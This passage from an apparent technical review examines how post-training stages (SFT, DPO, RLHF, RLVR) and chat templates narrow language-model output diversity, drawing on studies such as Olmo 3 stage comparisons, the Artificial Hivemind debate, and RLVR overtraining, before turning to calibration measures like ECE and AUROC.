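The less varied models also gave better answers. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's output with a reference answer. For general instructions, they used SFT and RLHF models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that also started from LLaMA 7B. RLHF beat SFT on all three sets of test instructions. Its lead held up best on the least familiar set, which had multi-step instructions such as summarizing the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

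The results for summaries of unfamiliar text are less certain. When the researchers checked GPT-4 against human labelers on news articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summary above the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. The labelers preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues also compared the variety of responses to general instructions, and found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that the measures, which were designed for texts of about a sentence, work poorly on longer responses. The RLHF model's responses were also longer, which distorts most diversity scores. Their clear evidence of lost variety therefore comes only from summarization, where users rarely want many different summaries of the same text.

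### The puzzle of the KL penalty

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA summarization models with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. A stronger penalty made the summaries of a given post less varied and generally worse. The effect on variety was the opposite of what one would expect, because raising $\beta$ holds the model closer to the more varied SFT model.

Lower quality is unsurprising, since a strong penalty limits how much the model can gain from the reward. The fall in variety is harder to explain. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimum should be fairly close to the SFT model, so training probably did not reach it. If training handled the penalty's entropy term badly, the remaining term would push the model toward the SFT model's single most probable summary, and a stronger penalty would push harder. Kirk and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation. Their result still shows that developers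 can't assume a higher $\beta$ will restore variety.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks call for unpredictable outputs. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. Three were taken after successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, which applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which was trained with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several sampled responses for training). None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF with a learned reward model.

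The researchers first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, while the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Llama Instruct chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training amplified an existing bias.

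When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the totals for each number were much more even. At 70 billion parameters, the full Tülu model's totals were closer to even than the base model's. But the post-trained models' totals were more even partly because these models avoided repeats. Ten random draws from 11 numbers usually include about three repeats, and fewer than one sequence in 600 has none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models and zero for every post-trained model. People also avoid repeats when they try to make up random sequences.

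A predictable player can lose to an opponent who knows its habits. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that read the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
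| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, the program always searched whichever of the seven hiding places the model was most likely to choose, so a model lost more often the more strongly it favoured one place. The base model lost 25% of rounds and Llama Instruct lost 69%, compared with 14% for random play. In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. SFT alone accounts for more than half of the decline in hide-and-seek and part of the decline in rock-paper-scissors.

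West and Potts then tested creativity with four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The 70-billion-parameter base model, the full Tülu model and Llama Instruct each wrote five poems per topic. People saw random pairs of poems and chose the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic, but its poems had a low median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

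People's preferences were nearly unrelated to originality (average rank correlation −0.08) and moderately related to pleasantness (0.34). A reward model trained on such preferences would do little to reward originality. The contests were small, with 60 poems and 720 comparisons. The base model's one win suggests that people disagreed about its poems.

### Similarity within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition in models' responses to real user requests. They selected about 26,000 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page, from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 responses from each of more than 70 models, and they report 25 of the models in detail. The sampling settings, a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling at 0.9, allowed plenty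 of variety.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, measured with OpenAI's sentence embeddings. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto. Combining several models may therefore add less variety than a user would expect.

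Jiang and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions, so these figures do not measure the effect of RLHF. The similarity could come from pretraining data, post-training, memorization or models training on each other's outputs.

Their human ratings do suggest how preference training could contribute. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. When people rated responses about equally, reward models' scores matched the human averages less well. Some of this drop is statistical, since correlations tend to fall when the ratings span a narrower range. But if a reward model assigns different scores to equally good responses, training with a small $\beta$ amplifies those arbitrary differences.

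Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those of random pairs of responses, mostly to different requests, which were only 0.1 to 0.2. They describe this comparison as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and many words even if their ideas differ. Using responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

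Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real. The new baseline also comes from models, so it may include a style that all of them share.

The two teams also disagree about how models describe time. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and saw two groups in a plot of the responses, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. The river appeared in 90% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 new responses from 15 more recent models, the river appeared in 81%. One idea therefore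 dominates even more than the description of two groups implies. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is an old metaphor for time, and a hundred people might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human responses but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without a human baseline, we cannot tell from the similarity scores whether models' answers are less varied than those of the writers they might replace.

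### Counting only outputs of good quality

Some of a base model's variety consists of failures. A program that crashes differs from one that works, but a programmer has no use for it. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only the different outputs that are good enough to use, which they call effective semantic diversity. For $K$ outputs from one prompt, it is:

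$$D = \frac{\text{number of different valid outputs}}{K}$$

Variety in what programs do can be measured without a human or AI judge. One study turned 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks by describing only the input and letting the model decide what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a value. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test input, even if their code differed.

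Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 10 are valid and 9 of those behave differently from one another. A preference-trained model also writes 32, of which 20 are valid and 14 of those behave differently. Variety among the valid programs falls from 90% to 70%, but the user gets 14 different working programs instead of 9, so $D$ rises from 0.28 (9/32) to 0.44 (14/32).

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models and their Tülu versions. Preference-trained models were less varied than SFT models on the usual measures of wording, code structure and embedding distance. They also produced more duplicates among their valid programs. But they wrote so many more valid programs that they had higher effective diversity than both the SFT and base models. The gain over SFT was large and statistically significant for models trained with reinforcement learning,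 but small and possibly due to chance for models trained with DPO alone.

The researchers also tested 100 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Stories have no tests to pass, so each pair of stories received a score that combined quality and difference:

$$d(g, g') = V(g) \times V(g') \times \big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(g, g')\big)$$

$V$ is the quality of a story and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity of the two stories, both between 0 and 1. Shypula and colleagues report that preference-trained models again had a large, significant lead over SFT models, but their raw scores don't support this. The table shows those scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, averaged over three prompt styles, on a scale of 0 to 100.

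| | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.7 | 65.6 | 15.3 |
| Tülu, SFT only | 62.1 | 55.1 | 19.4 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | 89.9 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 90.7 | 26.0 | 18.1 |

Preference training raised quality by nearly half and cut variety by half, leaving effective diversity slightly below that of the SFT model. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu models showed the same pattern, with an effective diversity of 9.3 for the base model, 19.4 after SFT and 18.8 after the full training recipe. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct scored lower than the base model at both sizes, with 7.5 at 70 billion parameters and 4.0 at 8 billion.

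The formula also favours high quality because it multiplies the two stories' quality scores. If quality counted only once, the 70-billion-parameter SFT model would score about 34 and the full Tülu model about 24. The case that preference training increases useful variety is therefore strong for code, where validity is easy to define and many outputs fail. In fiction, post-training can improve on the base model, but most or all of the Tülu models' gain came at the SFT stage.

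### Opinions

RLHF can also reduce the variety of opinions a model expresses, because with a small $\beta$ it can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity. That might matter less if users could still get the minority view by asking for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether they can.

The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained two copies of a model, one toward each side. They held out about half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

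The study used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. At regular points in training, the researchers measured which side the model chose by default, whether it could choose either side when told to, and whether it could recognize which answer expressed a given side. A question counted toward the last two measures only if the model succeeded for both sides.

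| Llama 3.1, test questions | Before training | After SFT toward one side |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Chooses either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% |

The default starts at 50% because the average includes training toward both sides. The effects were about as strong on work and family questions, so the model had learned to favour a value rather than a set of answers. Dierking and colleagues found the same two kinds of loss with DPO and RLHF, and the losses grew as the KL penalty weakened.

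Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the loss. When Llama answered in its own words, a judge model rated each answer on a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral. Before training, answers averaged 6.28 toward the side named in the instructions. After SFT, they still averaged 5.12 when the instructions named the opposing side. The model could often argue for a view it no longer picked from a list, though less strongly than before.

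A model could fail the multiple-choice test because it refuses to voice a view or because it no longer recognizes that view. In most failures, the model also failed to recognize which answer matched the requested side. Dierking and colleagues then gave the one-sided Llama models further training only in identifying which answer expressed which side. After a small number of updates, recognition and the ability to choose either side both rose from near zero to over 90%, so the underlying ability was easy to recover. The models largely kept their trained default. The experiment doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the failures, because the recognition questions closely resembled the instructions to take a side, and training on the questions may have directly helped the models follow those instructions.

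The one-sided training was deliberately artificial. Developers don't normally train a model on hundreds of questions where the same value always wins, and real post-training mixes many goals. The RLHF runs also calculated the objective exactly over two fixed answers, whereas RLHF usually samples full responses. Dierking and colleagues say they did not design the experiment to describe released models. The experiment shows that strong pressure toward one view can damage a model's access to the opposite view, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

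For the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer decides how often each side should appear, and training penalizes departures from that target. If $p_\pi(s)$ is the share of the model's responses that express side $s$, and $q(s)$ is the target share, the objective for one prompt becomes:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

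The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new penalty. At the optimum, the share of each side is a compromise between its share under ordinary RLHF and the target:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \beta}$$

Suppose a model trained with ordinary RLHF would express one side in 99% of responses and the other in 1%, and the target is an even split. The optimum is 91% to 9% when $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, and 61% to 39% when $\lambda$ is nine times $\beta$. The relative probabilities of responses on the same side do not change, so the model still favours the better-scoring arguments for each view. If $\lambda$ stays fixed while $\beta$ approaches 0, both sides keep some probability, whereas under ordinary RLHF the probability of the lower-scoring side would approach 0.

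One judge model identifies the prompts that raise the chosen issue, and another rates the stance of each sampled response. The training program pools the ratings across those prompts and compares the result with the target. The model can therefore meet the target by taking different sides on different prompts, while still giving the same answer when a user repeats a question.

Dierking and colleagues ran only a preliminary test, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They rewarded one side of one value dimension and set a target for another. In both versions of the test, the model came to favour the rewarded side, and its stances on the other dimension moved closer to the target. They leave open whether a model trained this way can still take either side when told to.

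## Which stage of training narrows the outputs

Comparing a base model with a released model cannot show which stage of training narrowed the outputs. An early and widely repeated account attributed one model's habits to RLHF, but OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

In 2022 an essay on the forum LessWrong described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to customers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, whereas an older base model spread its answers fairly evenly. When asked whether bugs are real, it often replied that there was no simple answer. Even if the essay's author changed a few words in the middle of such a reply, the model often ended with the same sentence. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense. The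 essay attributed all this to RLHF, including in its original title.

A later correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reports that, according to several sources, OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Its author had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. The confusion was understandable because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for both the RLHF models in its research paper and the models it sold. OpenAI then explained that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also reports.

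This doesn't fully clear human preferences of blame. Suppose some earlier models write response $y$ with probability $p(y)$, and labelers give it the top rating with probability $a(y)$. The responses that survive the selection then have the distribution

$$p_{\text{data}}(y) \propto p(y)\, a(y)$$

This has the same form as the optimum of RLHF, with $a(y)$ in place of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If two responses are equally common, and labelers give one top marks 40% of the time and the other 20%, the first becomes twice as common as the other in the training data. One round of selection changes the distribution only mildly compared with RLHF at a small $\beta$, but the samples may already have been narrow. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, fine-tuning would have reproduced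 their tendencies.

A later post on the same forum compared text-davinci-002 with its base model and with text-davinci-003. The RLHF model, text-davinci-003, did not share the preference for 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, none of the three models was consistently the most or least varied. The post argued that there was no strong reason to expect RLHF to cause more collapse than ordinary fine-tuning, because RLHF has a KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

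Four prompts are little evidence either way, and the entropy of a single number may not reveal repetition in longer text. One commenter described an OpenAI model trained to write positive text, whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Each word of such a story could be hard to predict even though the ending never changes. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's. So the episode shows that SFT can produce narrow outputs, but it doesn't show that RLHF has no effect of its own.

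### Measuring one stage at a time

A better approach is to save a copy of the model after each stage and run the same tests on every copy. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) did this in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, using a series of models that they fine-tuned under controlled conditions. They measured variety in both next-token predictions and finished outputs. SFT and reward-based training affected the two kinds of variety differently, so the stage that appears responsible for the narrowing can depend on the measure used.

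*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports results for Zephyr, a model built from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Average entropy per token was 1.18 nats for the base model, 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO, equivalent to an even choice among 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2 tokens. DPO accounted for 70% of the fall. Liu also sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by the word pairs they shared. All ten answers fell into one group on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

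That rate counts only complete collapse, so a drop from ten groups to two would not affect it. It was 0.5% for a Tülu 3 model after DPO and RLVR, but 28.5% for the post-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.0% for its base version. Models that go through similar stages can therefore end up with very different amounts of variety.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that stories written by two generations of the open model OLMo became less varied with each training stage, and that DPO had a much stronger effect than SFT. Adding RLVR made little further difference. These results suggest that preference training is the main cause, but results from a newer generation of OLMo show a different pattern.

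### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the most detailed stage-by-stage study. It tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The developers of Olmo 3 released the training data and the model after every stage, so researchers can see what data each stage used.

All 13 versions come from one base model. Think models reason at length before answering. The developers trained them with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Instruct models answer directly and went through the same three stages. Their SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and their DPO used about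 260,000 pairs. For the RL-Zero line, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, producing six models trained on different rewards.

Karouzos and colleagues gave these models 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. For most tasks they used about 500 prompts, and each model wrote 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.95. They removed the reasoning from the Think models' outputs before comparing them. The table shows how much each stage changed variety of meaning, measured with sentence embeddings, in percentage points of the base model's score.

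| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT therefore removed the most variety in both lines, and DPO mattered much more in the Instruct line than in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues think the Think line lost so much variety at SFT because two teachers, however good, write in a limited range of ways, and a model that imitates them accurately becomes just as limited.

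The −38 for the Instruct line compares it with the base model, but the developers started its SFT stage from the Think model after SFT, which had 38% of the base model's variety left. The Instruct SFT stage raised that to 62%, a gain of 24 points, so the −38 doesn't show what the Instruct SFT data would do to the base model. The gain agrees with *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, which reports that SFT can move a model's variety up or down towards that of its training examples. SFT narrows a model when the examples are less varied than the model's outputs, which depends on who wrote the examples.

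DPO had a small effect in the Think line also partly because there was less left to remove. It removed 4 of the remaining 38 points there, or about 11%, and 23 of the remaining 62 in the Instruct line, or 37%. The same training might have produced different figures for each stage if the stages had been in a different order.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the embedding scores for four tasks. A score of 0 means that all 16 responses had the same meaning.

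| | News summaries (XSum) | Stories | Contested topics (PRISM) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.451 | 0.540 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.064 | 0.205 | 0.089 | 0.052 |
| Think, final | 0.092 | 0.199 | 0.091 | 0.051 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.141 | 0.105 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.083 | 0.225 | 0.096 | 0.141 |
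| Instruct, final | 0.081 | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.078 |

In the Instruct line, DPO removed 71% of the variety that remained in news summaries, but it increased variety in mathematics. Reinforcement learning then removed the equivalent of 37% of the base model's variety in mathematics, presumably because its reward favoured the most reliable way to reach the right answer. On contested topics, most of the loss of variety came before any preference training.

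In stories, the score for varied phrases (EAD) rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while variety of meaning fell by 63%. Someone who counted only distinct phrases could have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied. The base model may have scored low partly because it repeated itself, as base models often do at low temperatures.

### Errors removed and real narrowing

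Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check, and for these Karouzos and colleagues calculated variety twice: among all 16 responses ($D_a$) and among only the correct ones ($D_c$). They used $D_c$ only where a model had at least two correct responses. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

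Suppose training reduces variety from 0.30 to 0.10 among all responses, and from 0.20 to 0.08 among the correct ones. Variety falls by 0.20 overall and by 0.12 among correct responses, so 60% of the loss is real narrowing. The other 40% comes from the model making fewer mistakes, which had added variety.

Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a minimum length, and for 57% to 64% in mathematics. It accounted for 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. The low figures for code fit the finding by Shypula and colleagues that preference-trained models write more distinct working programs because fewer of their programs fail. Even so, the Think model's correct programs were quite alike on a measure of code structure.

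This reduces the benefit of majority voting, where a user samples several answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points from 56%, but the Think model's by only 0.4 points from 93%. The Think model had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models of similar accuracy. One RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

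Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't separate good variety from bad. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. That win rate doesn't measure variety, and the base model was easy to beat because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The effective number of different stories in a set of 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. SFT accounted for 88% of this loss of variety in the Think line and 78% in the Instruct line.

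### What the Olmo 3 results leave open

The RL-Zero models kept the most variety but improved the least. On GSM8K, they solved between 50% and 61% of problems per attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, and their stories were no better than the base model's. The fact that they kept 93% of its variety on average is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety while making a model much more useful. That average also includes large losses on open-ended instructions, where three of the six models kept only about half of the base model's variety.

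Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning caused the narrow answers. They made the Think models skip it by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. They conclude that this did not restore variety on any task, so the narrowing must lie in the model's parameters. Their scores are consistent with this on most tasks, but not on summarization. When the final Think model skipped its reasoning, the variety of its summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.092 to 0.167 on XSum. Summary quality fell sharply on at least one of the news collections, so the added variety may consist largely of bad summaries.

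The study covers one model family at one size. It cannot fully separate the effects of training method and data, because the Think and Instruct lines use different data at every supervised and preference stage, and the Instruct line starts from a partly trained Think model. Most importantly for RLHF, none of the 13 models went through reinforcement learning against a reward model learned from human preferences, so the study could not test whether small differences in learned rewards narrow the outputs further.

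### The part played by chat templates

Post-training also changes the format of a model's prompts. A chat template surrounds each message with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models normally receive plain text, so in many comparisons, the base and post-trained models differ in both their parameters and their prompt format.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, kept the parameters fixed and changed only the prompt format. They gave five post-trained models nine tasks, once with the full chat template and once with only the instruction. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. Removing it doubled the average embedding distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's completions of the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, they asked a model for 1,024 random news items. With the template, nearly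 all the items were about science, while without it the items also covered sports, health and politics.

One of the five models, Tülu 3 8B SFT, had no preference training, yet its story completions still became more varied without the template, with the distance rising from 0.39 to 0.56. A chat template can therefore narrow outputs without RLHF. Plain labels for the user and the assistant, without special markers, also reduced variety, though less than the full template did. Entropy was lower from the first tokens of the response, which suggests that the format leads the model to start in a habitual way.

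Some of the variety that returns without the template is not useful. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the Tülu 3 SFT data with a template, then tested it with and without the template. Removing the template lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 39% to 24% and compliance with checkable instructions from 31% to 16%. Without the template, the model may continue the text as a base model would instead of responding to the request, which makes the outputs more varied but less useful.

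Another copy, trained on plain instructions from the start, did better, solving 44% of the GSM8K problems and following 31% of the instructions. Its story continuations were more varied than those of the copy trained with the template (0.53 compared with 0.42), and so were its answers to factual questions (0.72 compared with 0.50), but its book recommendations were less varied. Both copies learned from the same examples with the same method, so the format of the prompts may cause part of the narrowing that researchers attribute to SFT.

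### Overtraining in RLVR

Research on reasoning models usually measures variety indirectly, with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

RLVR often raises Pass@1 but lowers Pass@k for large $k$. Suppose a model solves one problem in 70% of attempts and a harder one in 2%. Its average Pass@1 is 36%, and its average Pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training changes the success rates to 76% and 0.1%, average Pass@1 rises to 38%, but average Pass@256 falls to about 61%, because the model now has only about a 23% chance of solving the harder problem in 256 attempts.

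Pass@k does not depend on how varied the correct answers to a problem are. If a model lost all but one of its ways of solving a problem and $p$ stayed the same, its Pass@k would not change. A falling Pass@256 therefore shows that $p$ has fallen close to zero on some problems, which is related to a loss of variety but distinct from it.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall to training that continues after it has stopped being useful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Between passes 5 and 20, the success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on a separate test stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average Pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and Pass@256 fell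 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

By the end, most of the training went to problems that the model had already mastered. Problems that it solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 16% of the total early on and 64% later. Chen and colleagues argue that a single success in eight attempts makes further training on a problem useless for Pass@256. If the true success rate is 1/8, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about $10^{-15}$. But one success in eight is weak evidence that the true rate is close to 1/8. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% produces a success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its Pass@256 is only 72%, so training on it could still help.

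Their strongest evidence comes from changing which problems they trained the model on. When they updated it only on problems where all eight current attempts had failed, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. When they trained on problems with higher success rates instead, Pass@256 fell, and it fell further as the success rate went up. RLVR can therefore extend the range of problems a model solves, and much of the loss in Pass@256 depends on the choice of problems and the length of training.

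Some narrowing in reasoning models happens before reinforcement learning begins, so overtraining does not explain all of it. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that Pass@k falls quickly during SFT even as Pass@1 improves, and does not recover during the reinforcement learning that follows. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that two standard reinforcement learning algorithms inevitably lose variety without a KL penalty. The Olmo 3 developers used a version of one of them, GRPO, without this penalty, yet variety of meaning rose slightly during reinforcement learning in the Think line. The proof describes the eventual result of continued training, whereas the Think model started with very narrow outputs and trained for a limited time on many kinds of problem.

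### What can be charged to RLHF

The cleanest evidence that RLHF itself narrows outputs is still Kirk and colleagues' controlled comparison with SFT, although it showed a clear loss of variety only in summarization.

Studies of DPO support the broader claim that preference training narrows outputs, but they disagree about how much. The preference stage accounts for about 6% of the final loss of variety in meaning in Olmo 3 Think, 35% in Olmo 3 Instruct, and 70% of the loss of token entropy in Zephyr. These figures use different measures, and each depends on how much variety remained after SFT, but they do show that preference training's share of the narrowing varies between released models.

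RLHF may also be responsible for some of the loss of variety that appears at the SFT stage. Developers now often take their SFT examples from other post-trained models, as the Olmo 3 developers did with GPT-4. If RLHF made those models' answers more alike, a model trained to imitate them will lose variety without going through RLHF itself. To measure RLHF's direct effect, researchers would need to start several runs from one SFT model, use the same prompts and chat template, and continue each run with a different method (more SFT, DPO, RLHF or RLVR) until the responses were equally good. None of these studies made that comparison.

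## What happens to calibration

As training makes a model's samples more alike, the confidence implied by their agreement rises, whether or not the answers become more accurate. If confidence rises more than accuracy, a well-calibrated model becomes overconfident.

### Measuring calibration error

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

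$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 50 questions at 60% confidence and gets 30 right, then answers another 50 at 90% confidence and gets 44 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in the 60% bin and exceeds it by 0.02 in the 90% bin, because 44 out of 50 is 88%. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.01, and overall accuracy is 74%. After further training, the model answers all 100 questions at 95% confidence and gets 78 right. Accuracy has risen by 4 percentage points, but the ECE is now 0.17.

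The model's confidence has also become less useful. Before the extra training, a user who double-checked only the answers at 60% confidence would have caught 20 of the 26 errors. Afterwards, confidence no longer distinguishes the 22 wrong answers from the right ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In this example it falls from 0.68 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

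A low calibration error does not guarantee a high AUROC. As Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a model has no calibration error if it always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence. If the model above reported 78% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a user could not tell which answers to check.

### Three kinds of confidence

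Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. Confidence in a written answer is harder to measure, because the model splits its probability between phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Measuring agreement among samples avoids this problem. A program asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

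A model can also state its confidence, as a number or with a word such as "probably". It might answer "Canberra" in every sample and add each time that it is about 70% sure.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn against treating such measures as interchangeable. Users normally see only the text, so they rely on what the model writes about its confidence. Software with access to the probabilities can use those instead.

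### Why next-token training rewards calibration

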